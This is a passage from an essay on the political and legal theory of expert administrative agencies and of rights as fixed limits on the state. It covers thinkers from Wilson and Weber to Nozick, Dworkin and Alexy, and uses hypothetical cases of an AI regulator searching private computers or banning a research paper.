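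Wilson wanted officials to have "large powers and unhampered discretion". He thought this would make them more responsible, because the public can easily watch one person who holds power openly, whereas nobody knows whom to blame when many people share it. He wanted public opinion to be an "authoritative critic" of policy and keep out of daily details, much as a householder leaves the cook to manage the oven. He agreed that an official class cut off from the public would be hateful. To prevent this, he relied on elected statesmen, and the department heads who answered to them, to make policy.

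Officials with a wide choice of means can also decide much about ends, and a critic who cannot follow the details will not notice. Wilson admitted that anyone trying to draw the line department by department would get lost among the exceptions. His essay later became a founding text. Stillman, in *Woodrow Wilson and the Study of Administration*, quotes the historian Leonard White's verdict that it "introduced this country to the idea of administration".

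Frank Goodnow, the first president of the American Political Science Association, extended the distinction to the whole state. His *Politics and Administration* (1900) replaced the traditional three branches of government with two functions. Politics expresses the state's will, and administration carries it out. He conceded that no government had ever given each function to a separate body, since executives fill in the details of laws and legislatures supervise how officials apply them.

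His case for protecting administration was a democratic one. American state legislatures had tried to control officials by writing their duties into law in great detail and leaving the courts to enforce them. No superior could coordinate the officials' work, so the political parties did it, by choosing both the legislators and the people who carried out the laws. A party that held the offices could then use them to influence elections, or to thwart the voters' decision afterwards. Goodnow wanted a sphere of administration in which everyone recognised the influence of politics as "baneful", while the party in power kept control through the legislature and the heads of departments. (He also thought that social expediency, not natural right, should set the bounds of individual freedom, as a critic in the Claremont Review of Books emphasises.)

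This argument works best against parties that hand out government jobs as rewards. It works less well for a commission whose railway rates can enrich or ruin a town, because those decisions are political whoever makes them. In *Partisan Politics and Administrative Agencies*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider rejects insulation altogether. He argues that elections, parties and public debate all exist ultimately to control administration, so it makes little sense to say they contaminate it.

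### Why trained officials are hard to control

The German sociologist Max Weber explained why modern states need trained officials and why they struggle to control them. *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, describes bureaucracy in its pure form. Officials have fixed duties and a place in a hierarchy. They get their posts through training, work full-time, keep written files and apply general rules. Weber thought bureaucracy was faster, more precise and more predictable than government by local notables or part-time amateurs, and he expected it to replace these older forms much as machines replace handwork.

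But training also gives officials power over their nominal masters. A minister is an amateur among the experts in his own department, and they protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber thus gives a good reason to doubt Wilson's view that concentrated power is easy to watch. In his political writings at the end of the First World War, Weber wanted a parliament strong enough to investigate the administration and break its monopoly on information. He also thought that officials and politicians had different duties. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as if he agreed with it. A politician has to take personal responsibility for what he orders.

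James Landis, who had helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then chaired it, was much less worried. He was dean of Harvard Law School when he gave the lectures that became *The Administrative Process* (1938). *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) recounts that in 1937 a committee advising President Roosevelt called the independent commissions a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government while arguing for presidential control. Landis surprised his former colleagues in the administration by defending the commissions' independence. He distrusted legislators as well as presidents, and he thought that professional standards had sometimes suffered in agencies with political superiors.

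Landis thought agencies existed because courts, which hear one dispute at a time, and legislatures could not supervise an industry from day to day. An agency can, and it becomes expert through that experience. Landis saw nothing sinister in letting the same body make rules, prosecute and judge, since the managers of a large business also combine similar powers.

In his fourth lecture, published separately as *Administrative Policies and the Courts*, Landis used this argument against the judges. When an agency set the prices a utility could charge, the Supreme Court required a court to decide for itself what the company's property was worth. The record in one New York telephone case ran to 36,893 pages, and such disputes could last ten or fifteen years. Landis quoted a lower court that found it very odd that the Constitution should make untrained jurors' findings conclusive yet forbid Congress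 to give a trained agency's findings the same force. He added that if judges should defer to an agency on the facts because it knows more, they should also defer to it on some questions of law, such as whether a trade practice is unfair.

Landis's comparison with juries supports his argument less than he wanted, because jurors have their authority as citizens, not as experts. He also recognised cases that his principle did not cover. He would not criticise judges who insisted on deciding for themselves whether a person facing deportation was a citizen. That question affects personal liberty and requires little expertise.

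Landis's confidence in agencies did not last. In 1960 he wrote a report for President-elect Kennedy that criticised the agencies' delays and the quality of their appointed heads. He cited the Federal Power Commission's estimate that it could not catch up with its natural-gas price cases until 2043, even with three times the staff. According to Cuéllar, Landis by then favoured a larger role for the President in managing the agencies.

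### Whether the public can judge experts

Wilson had given the public the job of critic, but in the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that it could do the job. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that people act on pictures in their heads, which they assemble from news reports and stereotypes about events they never see. He proposed that each government department have a bureau of experts to collect facts for officials and Congress. The experts would have no say or stake in the decisions. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he compared the ordinary citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row. He thought such a citizen could not direct public affairs but could support or oppose the people who did, using simple tests such as whether each side would submit its claims to an open inquiry.

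The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but not the small role it left for citizens. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with private interests and lose knowledge they need for their work. Dewey wanted better schooling, reporting and public discussion, so that people could judge what the experts' findings meant for their common concerns. He did not expect citizens to carry out the technical investigations themselves.

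Later writers recast the disagreement between Lippmann and Dewey as one between an elitist and a democrat. The sociologist Michael Schudson objected in 2008 that Lippmann had wanted experts to inform officials and had never proposed that they rule. The two men's actual disagreement was about why the public is ignorant. Lippmann thought that people would always lack the time and attention for most public questions, while Dewey blamed social conditions that reformers could change. Lippmann seems right about attention, since nobody can follow the work of every agency. But Dewey also argued that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, and people can know how a policy hurts them without following every agency. A commission that sets freight rates needs to hear from farmers about the harm those rates cause, whether or not the farmers understand railway accounts. The comparison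 helps less with a rare disaster, because nobody has experienced the harm until it happens.

Harold Laski, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, thought experts themselves needed more scrutiny. His pamphlet *The Limitations of the Expert* (1931) argues that years spent on one subject weaken people's common sense. In his view, specialists resist new ideas that threaten their conclusions, discount evidence from outside their own ranks and see every problem as mainly about their own field. Worst of all, they move from facts to recommendations without noticing that the recommendations depend on values, on which they have no special authority. Laski concluded that experts are invaluable as advisers but unfit to rule, and that statesmen must make the final decision.

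Most of these complaints are generalisations about character, and politicians also close ranks and cling to old opinions. The complaint about values is stronger because it applies even to modest and open-minded experts. Dodds nevertheless thought, in *The Role of the Expert in Government*, that experts were winning, and that government by experts was slowly replacing the government by gentry that had lasted in the United States until Andrew Jackson became president.

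### Professional conscience or political command

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 1940 that commands from politicians could not be enough to keep expert officials responsible, because officials make policy while carrying it out. He thought a responsible official must answer to technical knowledge as well as to popular feeling. Other specialists can tell when an official has ignored the knowledge of their profession, he argued, and their opinion restrains him even when no politician understands the question. Friedrich also opposed rules that forbade officials to speak publicly, since he thought citizens were entitled to hear officials' views on vital matters.

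Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied in 1941 that being responsible means answering to somebody else who can correct or dismiss you, which is different from having a sense of duty. He therefore argued that elected representatives should direct officials in as much detail as is technically feasible. Finer admitted that the public may choose unwisely, but he thought it had the right to. He used the word "overfeasance" for what officials do when they exceed their instructions out of zeal, and he thought Friedrich's approach would encourage it.

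In a hypothetical case, a transport minister has the legal power to decide whether an old railway bridge stays open. The ministry's chief engineer inspects it and estimates a 1% chance that it will collapse under a train before repairs in the spring. Closing it would cut off a valley from its hospital and markets for the winter. The minister orders the engineer to keep it open.

Finer thought the engineer should state the objection to the minister and then obey or resign. Weber gave the same answer, and there is a good argument for it. Engineers know how strong the bridge is, but they have no special knowledge of whether people in a valley should accept a 1% risk to reach a hospital. They may also lean towards caution, because people will blame them for a collapse but not for a patient who dies on a longer road. If the engineer could close the bridge against orders, voters would have no way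 to reverse the decision.

But Finer's method depends on somebody finding out. Parliament cannot hold the minister to account for a warning it never sees, and the minister has a strong incentive to hide the warning. Friedrich's method can work before the accident. An engineer who cares what other engineers think of him will not certify an unsound bridge, and he may tell the public what he found.

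Each of them is right about a different part of the engineer's job. Professional standards should govern his report, and nobody should be able to order him to falsify it. The minister should make the decision, but the report should go automatically to someone the minister does not control. Britain has a similar procedure for public spending. A department's top official who thinks a project is poor value can ask the minister for a written order. If the minister gives one, the official must carry it out and send the papers to the national auditor.

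One severe test of the procedure came in 1991, when Tim Lankester, the top official at Britain's overseas aid department, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered him in writing to go ahead, and he did. Auditors reported on the project in 1993, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. The written objection helped Parliament establish who was responsible, as Finer would have wanted, but the public learned about it more than two years after the order. A delay like that is tolerable for a bad investment, but when a bridge might fall down this winter, the legislature would do better to decide in advance which dangers allow an engineer to stop the trains at once.

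### Facts, values and scattered knowledge

Separating the engineer's report from the minister's decision assumes that facts can be distinguished from values. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the most careful defence of that assumption, after discrediting much of the existing science of administration. In 1946 he pointed out that its principles came in contradictory pairs, like proverbs. One was that a manager should supervise only a few people, and another was that an organisation should have few layers. But an organisation with 4,096 workers needs six layers of managers if each supervises four people, and only four layers if each supervises eight. Nobody can follow both principles at once, and neither includes a way to choose between them.

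In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon replaced the distinction between politics and administration with one between facts and values. Most decisions rest on premises of both kinds, so Simon accepted that officials would have to make some value judgements. He thought a science of administration could still study the factual premises and establish which means lead to which ends.

Dwight Waldo, a political scientist, answered that the supposedly neutral science of administration had always contained a political philosophy. In *The Administrative State* (1948) he argued that efficiency, its main standard, means nothing until someone says what the work is for. An office that processes deportations faster is more efficient only to people who want the deportations. In an exchange with Herbert Simon in 1952, he added that deciding means choosing between alternatives, which always involves values.

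Simon could accept that last point, because he was separating the premises within a decision, not the decisions themselves. He seems right as a matter of logic, but Waldo is right about institutions, because an agency's staff make whole decisions and cannot set the value premises aside. *Science and Values of Administration* (1960) suggests a way to accept both conclusions. An applied science can state principles of action only if it assumes that certain values stay constant, and some values are constant enough for this to be safe. On this view, there can be a science of delivering the mail, because nearly everyone wants the mail to arrive. Applied science gives much less guidance to an agency whose purposes are in dispute.

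Dickinson borrows Friedrich Hayek's objection about local knowledge to argue against expert agencies. The objection applies even when everyone agrees about the purpose. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek gave the example of a shortage of tin. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing what caused the shortage. A planner seeking the same result would have to discover who could most easily do without tin.

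*The Road to Serfdom* (1944) adds that economic planning conflicts with the rule of law. Under the rule of law, as Hayek defined it, the government acts by rules that it announces beforehand, so people can predict what it will do. An official who decides how many pigs farmers should raise or how many buses should run cannot work from such rules, because he has to weigh the interests of particular people as circumstances change. A legislature will never agree on thousands of such choices, so it hands them to experts, and their opinion about which interests matter more becomes law.

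Hayek accepted some regulation, including general bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, and he recognised that prices do not reflect harms such as factory smoke, which fall on people outside the bargain. His argument therefore counts heavily against agencies that manage prices and production, like the one whose gas cases would have lasted until 2043, but less against an agency that enforces the same safety rule for everyone. Agencies that approve or refuse one applicant at a time under a vague standard fall in between, and they are open to his objection about law even if they have all the knowledge they need.

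### The lawyers' revolt and the compromise of 1946

Lawyers were complaining about official discretion before the New Deal. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice of England, published *The New Despotism* in 1929. He attacked Acts of Parliament that let ministers make regulations with the force of law, sometimes changing the Act itself, and barred courts from reviewing the minister's decision. He suspected officials of seeking such powers deliberately. The government appointed a committee, whose members included Laski. In 1932 it reported that a modern state could not avoid delegating these powers, but recommended closer scrutiny by Parliament and the courts.

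In the United States the leading critic was Roscoe Pound, Landis's predecessor as dean at Harvard. In a 1938 report for the American Bar Association, he warned of "administrative absolutism", meaning a centralised administration that makes its own rules and escapes review by judges. He charged that agencies tended to decide cases without a hearing, listen to only one side, rely on evidence the parties had never seen, and act as both prosecutor and judge.

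Some of the rhetoric was exaggerated. In a case from 1936, the SEC suspected a promoter of filing false statements about securities he wanted to sell. He tried to withdraw the filing, but the SEC refused because it wanted to expose any fraud at a public hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the SEC, and Justice Sutherland's opinion compared its conduct to the abuses of the Star Chamber, a notorious royal court of the seventeenth century. Landis complained that for months afterwards promoters answered every investigation with the same accusation. He was not neutral, since he had been the SEC's chairman at the time, but three of the justices had also sided with the SEC. Pound's complaint about prosecutors who judge their own cases was more serious, and Landis's comparison with business managers does not answer it, because a company's managers cannot fine the public.

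Congress sided with the critics in 1940 by passing the Walter-Logan bill. The bill would have required agencies to hold public hearings before issuing rules, and would have let anyone substantially affected challenge a new rule in a federal appeals court in Washington before the agency applied it. Roosevelt vetoed the bill that December, blaming it on lawyers who wanted to conduct all government through lawsuits and on interests that wanted to escape regulation. The House failed to override the veto.

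He had also wanted to wait for the report of a committee of experts, which the Attorney General had set up in 1939 to study how agencies worked. When the committee reported in 1941, the majority wanted to leave agencies a good deal of flexibility, while a minority wanted a stricter code of procedure. After the war, Congress drew on both positions in the Administrative Procedure Act, which it passed in 1946 without a recorded vote against.

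The Act normally requires an agency making a rule to publish its proposal, let anyone comment and briefly explain the basis of the final version. In formal cases, officials who investigate or prosecute may not help decide the outcome, and the examiner who hears the evidence has some protection from the agency's leaders. Courts can set aside action that is arbitrary or outside the agency's legal powers, and findings from formal hearings need substantial evidence. In 1950 Justice Robert Jackson called the Act "a formula upon which opposing social and political forces have come to rest". Pound's side got hearings and a division of labour inside each agency, while Landis's side kept agencies that could make rules, prosecute and judge, and in most cases avoided a fresh trial of the facts in court.

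Fundamental attacks on the administrative state subsided for about half a century. Thomas (2026), in *Legitimacy and the Problem of the Administrative State*, traces their return. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argued in 2014 that administrative law revives the lawless power of English kings, a charge similar to Hewart's. The historian Daniel Ernst sees the 1946 Act as a careful compromise that protected long-standing safeguards. William Novak, another historian, argues that American regulation has deep local roots and that national agencies grew out of popular demand. Thomas doubts that such history can settle the matter, because someone who believes that the Constitution strictly separates the powers of government will not change his mind on learning that the public once wanted them combined. Many critics also object mainly to what agencies became after 1946.

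Caputo shares part of that last complaint. He argues that each generation gave agencies more technical ability and then added procedures to control them, because judges and legislators could no longer assess the substance. The procedures themselves have become hard to understand. A recent revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it introduced the rule with 200 pages of explanation, although the 1946 Act requires only a "concise general statement".

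He thinks AI could ease this conflict between ability and accountability. Agencies could use it to sort comments and claims, and courts, Congress and the public could use it to query large technical records and find the assumptions behind a decision. Agencies would have to document and test their AI systems, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited theirs properly. This is a promising answer to Lippmann, whose citizens lacked the time to read 200 pages. It does less to answer Waldo, because a program that picks out the important assumptions in a rule needs a standard of importance, and an agency, a polluter and an asthma patient could each want a different one. Cuéllar made a related point before such systems existed, writing that Landis never fully recognised the tension between technical decision-making, whether by agency scientists or adaptive algorithms, and the political pressures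 that make democracy messy but also help make it legitimate.

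## What makes a right a fixed limit on the state

The Administrative Procedure Act mostly governs how an agency reaches its decisions. Some rights restrict the result itself, but they differ in how much public benefit it takes to override them. Suppose an AI agency wants to read the private messages of a laboratory's researchers. A right to privacy could have any of five strengths:

1. **An absolute bar.** The agency may never read the messages, whatever happens as a result.
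2. **A threshold bar.** The agency may read them only to prevent some very great harm, such as 1,000 deaths. Smaller benefits count for nothing.
3. **A proportionality test.** The agency must show that reading the messages would help, that no gentler method would work as well, and that the gain is important enough to justify the intrusion.
4. **Open balancing.** The agency adds up the benefits and the costs, including the loss of privacy, and reads the messages if the benefits are larger.
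5. **A right to procedure alone.** The agency must first take certain steps, such as hearing the researchers' objections. After that it may read the messages for any lawful reason.

An absolute bar is a fixed limit because no judgement about costs and benefits can lift it. Open balancing is not a fixed limit. A threshold bar is fixed if someone other than the agency sets the threshold beforehand, because below it the agency cannot override the right by showing a net benefit. A procedural right can fix the steps an agency must follow, but it leaves the result open. Proportionality is the hardest to classify.

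### Absolute bars and thresholds

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argued that what people may not do to one another limits what they may do through a state, so an official may not do anything that would be morally wrong for a private person. Nozick called these limits side constraints because they restrict how people may pursue their goals and are not goals themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference between a constraint and a goal with a killer who is about to murder three people. A bystander can save them only by killing a fourth, innocent person. Someone whose goal was to minimise murders would kill the fourth person, but a side constraint forbids it.

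Nozick treated rights as fixed limits on the state because people lead separate lives. Someone who endures the dentist's drill benefits later, but someone the state sacrifices for others gets nothing back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian can reply that it is rational to reduce the total burden, whoever bears it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects instead that Nozick moves from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might show that people have some protection against being sacrificed without showing that the protection is unlimited.

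Nozick was less absolute about rights than his reputation suggests. In a footnote he left open whether side constraints give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". In his chapter on risk he allowed people to cross some of each other's boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation. Under that rule, an agency could search a computer and pay the owner for the loss. Its budget might limit how much it searched, but the rule would not forbid any search whose victims it could fully compensate.

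Many philosophers who believe in constraints accept only threshold constraints, which Rawling's *Deontology* defines as bans that hold up to a certain point. It is hard to decide where that point should be. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, the agency may not search a computer to save 999 people but may search it to save 1,000, though the owner is no more guilty in the second case. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected in 2000 that such thresholds are arbitrary. This is a real problem for a theory of morality but a smaller one for a legal system, which already has to choose a voting age and a speed limit. A somewhat arbitrary line still restrains officials if they cannot move it once they know which case is before them.

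The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of how rights weigh against public benefits. *Taking Rights Seriously* (Dworkin, 1977) contrasts rights with collective goals such as economic efficiency, which allow the state to give one person less because the community gains more overall. A right is a reason for a decision that protects its holder, even when that decision serves no other political aim. Reason's review of the book, also titled *Taking Rights Seriously*, quotes his summary that rights are "political trumps held by individuals".

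Dworkin called rights trumps, but he accepted that a government may override a right to prevent a catastrophe. Waldron (2000), in *Pildes on Dworkin's theory of rights*, explains that trumps limit the kinds of reason a state may invoke and do not protect an interest against every demand. An agency might therefore be free to search a laboratory's computers for a stolen model, but not to find out which employees have criticised the agency. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, critics of Dworkin's 1970 essay on rights agreed with him that a right is not basic if the state may violate it whenever doing so would make the community slightly happier.

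People can support fixed limits on the state without accepting Nozick's moral philosophy. Dworkin describes a theory that grants a right to free speech because recognising the right raises average welfare in the long run. That theory can still require officials to protect each speaker without calculating the effect on welfare every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, sometimes assess rules instead of single acts to avoid justifying the killing of an innocent person for a better outcome. Consequentialists have reason to want a fixed limit if officials get worse results by weighing every case than by following a rule.

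### Proportionality and the weight formula

Under proportionality, the state should respect a right as far as possible, given the facts and the other things that matter. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, calls such a requirement a principle, whereas a rule is either obeyed or broken. He derives three tests from this idea, with examples from Germany's Constitutional Court. A restriction must be suitable, so the state could not make falconers pass a shooting exam. It must be necessary, so the state could not ban puffed-rice sweets that looked like chocolate when a label would protect buyers equally well. And the more a restriction damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one.

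Alexy puts the last test into a formula:

W = (I1 × A1 × R1) / (I2 × A2 × R2)

The numerator is for the right and the denominator is for the competing aim. I is the intensity of interference. In the numerator, it measures how badly the restriction harms the right, and in the denominator, how badly the aim would suffer without the restriction. A is the abstract weight, the importance of the right or the aim apart from the case. R is the reliability of the evidence for each effect. Alexy scores intensity as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), so the scores rise faster as interference gets worse. The right prevails if W is above 1, the restriction stands if W is below 1, and the state may choose if W is exactly 1.

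Suppose an agency wants to ban a research paper that explains how to remove the safeguards from a widely used model. All the numbers are illustrative. A complete ban seriously interferes with expression (I1 = 4), expression has an abstract weight of 2, and the ban would certainly silence the authors (R1 = 1). Publication could lead to deaths (I2 = 4), and life has an abstract weight of 4, but the evidence that criminals would succeed with the method is weak (R2 = 0.4). Then W = (4 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 0.4) = 8 / 6.4 = 1.25. Because W is greater than 1, the agency may not ban the paper.

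The agency then runs more tests and doubles R2 from 0.4 to 0.8. Now W = 8 / 12.8, or about 0.63, and the ban is lawful. Even an increase to 0.5 would have produced a tie and left the choice to the state. The right thus depends on one estimate, and the agency that wants the ban will often have produced the evidence for that estimate.

A judge could reverse the verdict again by giving expression the same abstract weight as life, which brings W back to 1.25. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy’s balancing*, objects that the method therefore gives wide and uncontrolled power to whoever assigns the weights. *Una vez más* criticises the arithmetic, arguing that the laws of balancing only mark the outer limits of an official's discretion and do not rank the choices within them. Alexy answers that each number stands for a claim the judge has to justify by argument, such as that an interference is serious.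 He is right that the formula shows people exactly what they disagree about, but it does not prevent a judge from accepting a bad argument.

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes two opposite complaints about balancing. One is that it takes away the force rights should have, and the other is that it lets courts take over decisions that belong to the democratic process. Alexy's theory partly answers the second complaint, because it leaves the legislature free when the two sides are equal. These points don't necessarily count against the German court, because *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* finds that his theory fits the court's practice only in part, and fits badly when the court strikes down a statute.

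So the balancing step is not a fixed limit, however carefully a judge does it. Suitability and necessity are closer to fixed limits, because an agency cannot excuse a needlessly intrusive method by pointing to its large benefits. But these tests don't guarantee people any minimum of privacy or speech, since even the most intrusive method passes both if no less intrusive method works as well.

Alexy does leave room for firmer limits. The drafters of a constitution can settle a conflict in advance by making a rule, as Germany's did when they abolished the death penalty and set detailed conditions for bugging homes. In the formula, an infinite abstract weight has the same effect, since no finite number can outweigh it. Alexy says judges should follow the rules because the constitution has authority, but he allows other principles to outweigh that authority in some cases. German judges, for example,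 have let the state require lawyers to pass an exam although the constitution's text puts no limit on the freedom to choose a profession.

Alexy makes a good point against relying on fixed limits alone. If the constitution guaranteed only a minimum of each right, the state could interfere seriously for a trivial reason as long as it left that minimum intact. This is a reason to apply a proportionality test to interference above the minimum, but not to give up the minimum.

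### Who decides whether the limit applies

A limit can be absolute in content and still fail to restrain the state. The UN Convention against Torture, which the United States ratified in 1994, says that no exceptional circumstances may justify torture. In an August 2002 memo, US Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that causing physical pain was torture only if the pain was as intense as that of organ failure or death. They also argued that the President's powers as commander-in-chief could override the American law against torture, and that interrogators who broke it might plead necessity or self-defence. That month CIA interrogators waterboarded one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times. The ban had not changed, but the government's own lawyers had reinterpreted what it covered and when it applied. The department did not withdraw their memo until 2004.

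A weaker right can therefore protect people better if someone independent applies it. A proportionality test applied by a court that examines the agency's evidence may stop more searches than an absolute ban on "abusive" searches that the agency interprets for itself. Landis wanted judges to defer to agencies on the facts and on some questions of law. If judges defer on both in the paper case, the agency supplies the value of R2 and decides what counts as serious harm, which leaves the court little to review.

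Precise wording also helps, because an official can argue about what "torture" means much more easily than about whether the state has executed someone. When the wording has to be vague, a procedural right may be the best protection. A warrant rule, for example, gives the decision to search the researchers' messages to a judge who gains nothing from reading them, though it does not guarantee that the messages stay private. If the rule has no exceptions, it is a fixed limit on how the state may search.

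### A 1% chance of mass death

An AI agency believes there is a 1% chance that someone will use a stolen model to make a virus that kills 10 million people. It says it can prevent this only by searching 100,000 private computers tonight without a warrant. Multiplying the deaths by their probability gives 100,000 expected deaths, or one for each computer searched.

| Strength of the right | May the agency search? |
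|---|---|
| Absolute bar | No |
| Threshold bar | Yes, if 100,000 expected deaths are enough; no, if the disaster must be likely |
| Proportionality test | It depends on where the 1% goes in the formula |
| Open balancing | Yes, and probably even at one chance in 100,000, which still means 100 expected deaths |
| Procedure alone | Yes, after the required steps; no, if a warrant is one of them |

The formula can give opposite verdicts on the same facts because it has no separate place for probability. This example keeps the abstract weights from the paper example and counts the searches as serious and certain. If a judge treats the 1% as the reliability of the claim that people will die, then W = (4 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 0.01) = 50, and the search is clearly unlawful. But the agency may have good evidence that the risk is 1%. The judge could then treat a 1% risk of mass death as a serious harm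 in itself, with a reliability of 0.8. W would be about 0.63, and the search would be lawful.

Another problem is that the scale stops at 4, so 10 million deaths can count no more than any other serious harm. If intensity had no maximum, a score above 200 for the deaths would justify the search even with reliability at 0.01. A score of 200 is only 50 times the score for "serious", and a judge could easily think that 10 million deaths are more than 50 times worse than one.

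Gorzoni, in *Structuring balancing within rational standards*, tests the formula on a German data-screening case. After the attacks of September 2001, police screened the records of millions of people for hidden terrorists. The German court rejected the search in 2006, ruling that it required evidence of a concrete danger and that a general threat was not enough. This requirement amounts to a threshold inside the proportionality test.

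Critics think this case refutes absolute bars. A rule that lets 10 million people die to keep some computers private looks reckless, especially since the dead would include many of the people whose privacy it protected. A follower of Nozick can say that the virus-maker, not the state, would be killing them. But even Nozick's minimal state exists to protect people's rights, so the fact that somebody else did the killing is a poor excuse for the state. If the agency has estimated correctly and has no other way to act, the critics have the better argument.

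Defenders of absolute bars can reply that nobody should take those two conditions on trust. If the agency judges whether its own threshold is met, the answer will always appear to be yes. The public will blame its officials far more for a missed catastrophe than for a pointless search. The officials also hold the evidence, and events can hardly ever prove them wrong. Suppose the agency makes 20 separate claims of a 1% risk of disaster. If every claim is accurate, there is an 82% chance that none of the disasters would have happened even without a search. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the chance is 98%. A long period without disasters is therefore very weak evidence of whether the agency exaggerates.

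American phone surveillance suggests that officials do misjudge such benefits. For years the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk and defended the programme as a protection against terrorism. In January 2014 an independent federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Judges had been approving the collection since 2006, but in secret proceedings where they normally heard only from the government.

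This reply is persuasive about who should judge the threshold, but it does not show that there should be no threshold. A legislature could require a judge to approve even an urgent search, by telephone if necessary, after hearing a lawyer argue against the agency. It could also require specific evidence about the computers in question, so that the agency could not justify a search just by imagining a large enough disaster. Under these rules, judges would sometimes refuse a search that would have saved many lives. An absolute bar would block life-saving action more often, so it makes most sense for acts that would hardly ever be the only way to prevent a catastrophe, such as jailing the agency's critics.

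## Does government by experts reject fixed limits?

A legislature can write a limit into an agency's powers, but the limit works only if the agency keeps to it or somebody makes it do so. Some critics think expert agencies are hostile to fixed limits by design. They blame the Progressives, American reformers of about 1890 to 1920, many of whom wanted trained administrators to govern a complex industrial society. Their argument has four steps:

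1. Leading Progressives held that rights come from society and change with its needs.
2. They designed expert administration on that view.
3. A body whose task is to meet changing needs will treat any limit on its power as provisional.
4. Government by experts therefore cannot accept fixed limits.

If this is right, it hardly matters which rights Congress writes into a law on frontier AI, because the regulator's staff will eventually find reasons to set them aside.

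*The Birth of the Administrative State* (Pestritto 2007) sets out much of the historical case, beginning with a dispute from the 1940s. The managers of a utility company bought some of its preferred shares while the SEC was reviewing a plan to reorganise it. No law or regulation forbade the purchase. The SEC then let the other holders of those shares, but not the managers, exchange them for shares in the new company. The Supreme Court ruled against the SEC in 1943 but for it in 1947, after the SEC had given new reasons. The Court said that requiring a rule in advance every time would make agencies too inflexible. The managers got their money back with 4% interest, but the SEC had made the rule they broke only after they bought the shares.

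### What Goodnow and Wilson thought about rights

The first step describes Frank Goodnow accurately. His *The American Conception of Liberty*, a lecture published in 1916, attacks the theory that people had natural rights before they had governments and kept those rights when they agreed to form a society. He pointed out that nobody had a record of such an agreement. He thought the theory had suited pioneers, who had to rely on themselves, but might become a "menace" in a crowded industrial country. He preferred the European view that a person's rights are conferred "not by his Creator, but rather by the society to which he belongs", with the legislature deciding what those rights are.

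Goodnow's immediate target was the American courts. Judges had struck down laws that limited working hours or made employers pay for accidents without proof of negligence, because they thought such laws took away liberty or property without due process. Goodnow answered that due process had historically been a right only to a procedure. Magna Carta promised that the king would imprison a freeman only by the lawful judgment of the man's peers or the law of the land. On this reading, due process gives people little protection against a legislature, since a statute is itself the law of the land.

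Goodnow went further when he discussed the "police power", the power to protect public health, safety and morals. He claimed that bills of rights did not restrict it, and that once the proper authority had decided a practice was vicious, the government could use all its force to suppress it. This clearly rejects fixed limits. Yet Goodnow also thought, for practical reasons, that it would be "highly undesirable" to take away the courts' power to strike down laws. He doubted that Americans, with their traditions and their weak respect for authority, could safely change so fast.

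Woodrow Wilson fits the description less well. In *What is Constitutional Government?*, Wilson (1908) wrote that "Liberty fixed in unalterable law would be no liberty at all." He thought each generation had to be free to adjust the balance between the government's power and the individual's privileges, and he complained that people talked nonsense about inalienable rights. But in the same chapter he wrote that "Liberty belongs to the individual, or it does not exist." He counted a written statement of individual rights and courts that the government cannot control among the essentials of a constitutional system. He also held that an official who exceeds his powers is no longer acting as an official, so his victim can sue him as he could anyone else.

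Critics more often quote Wilson's campaign speeches of 1912. In *What Is Progress?*, Wilson (1913) argued that the founders had built the Constitution like Newton's solar system, with each branch of government holding the others in place. He said a government is a living thing whose organs have to cooperate, so constitutions must be "Darwinian in structure and in practice". This was mainly an attack on checks and balances, and Slomski, in *Darwin and American public administration*, also finds that Wilson used Darwin against the separation of powers. Pestritto can fairly reply that the founders separated those powers to protect rights. But someone can want Congress and the President to work together more closely and still want a judge to stop an unlawful arrest. In the same speech, Wilson said he could not be a progressive unless that meant preserving the essentials of American institutions.

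Neither man's view of rights leads directly to the critics' conclusion. If Congress forbade an AI regulator to read private messages without a warrant, it could repeal the ban a year later, so the right would come from society and could change. Until the repeal, an official who read the messages without a warrant would be breaking the law, however great the need. Article V likewise lets the people's representatives amend any right in the American Constitution, but the police must respect those rights until they are amended. The critics' argument succeeds only if the experts themselves have the power to revise the limits, and Goodnow gave that power to the legislature.

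Critics can answer that officials seldom have to break a vaguely worded limit openly. In *Constitutional Government in the United States* (Teaching American History), Wilson was glad that the definitions in American constitutional law were "sufficiently broad and elastic". An official can stretch a broad definition a little each year without anyone voting to change it.

### Whether that view shaped the agencies

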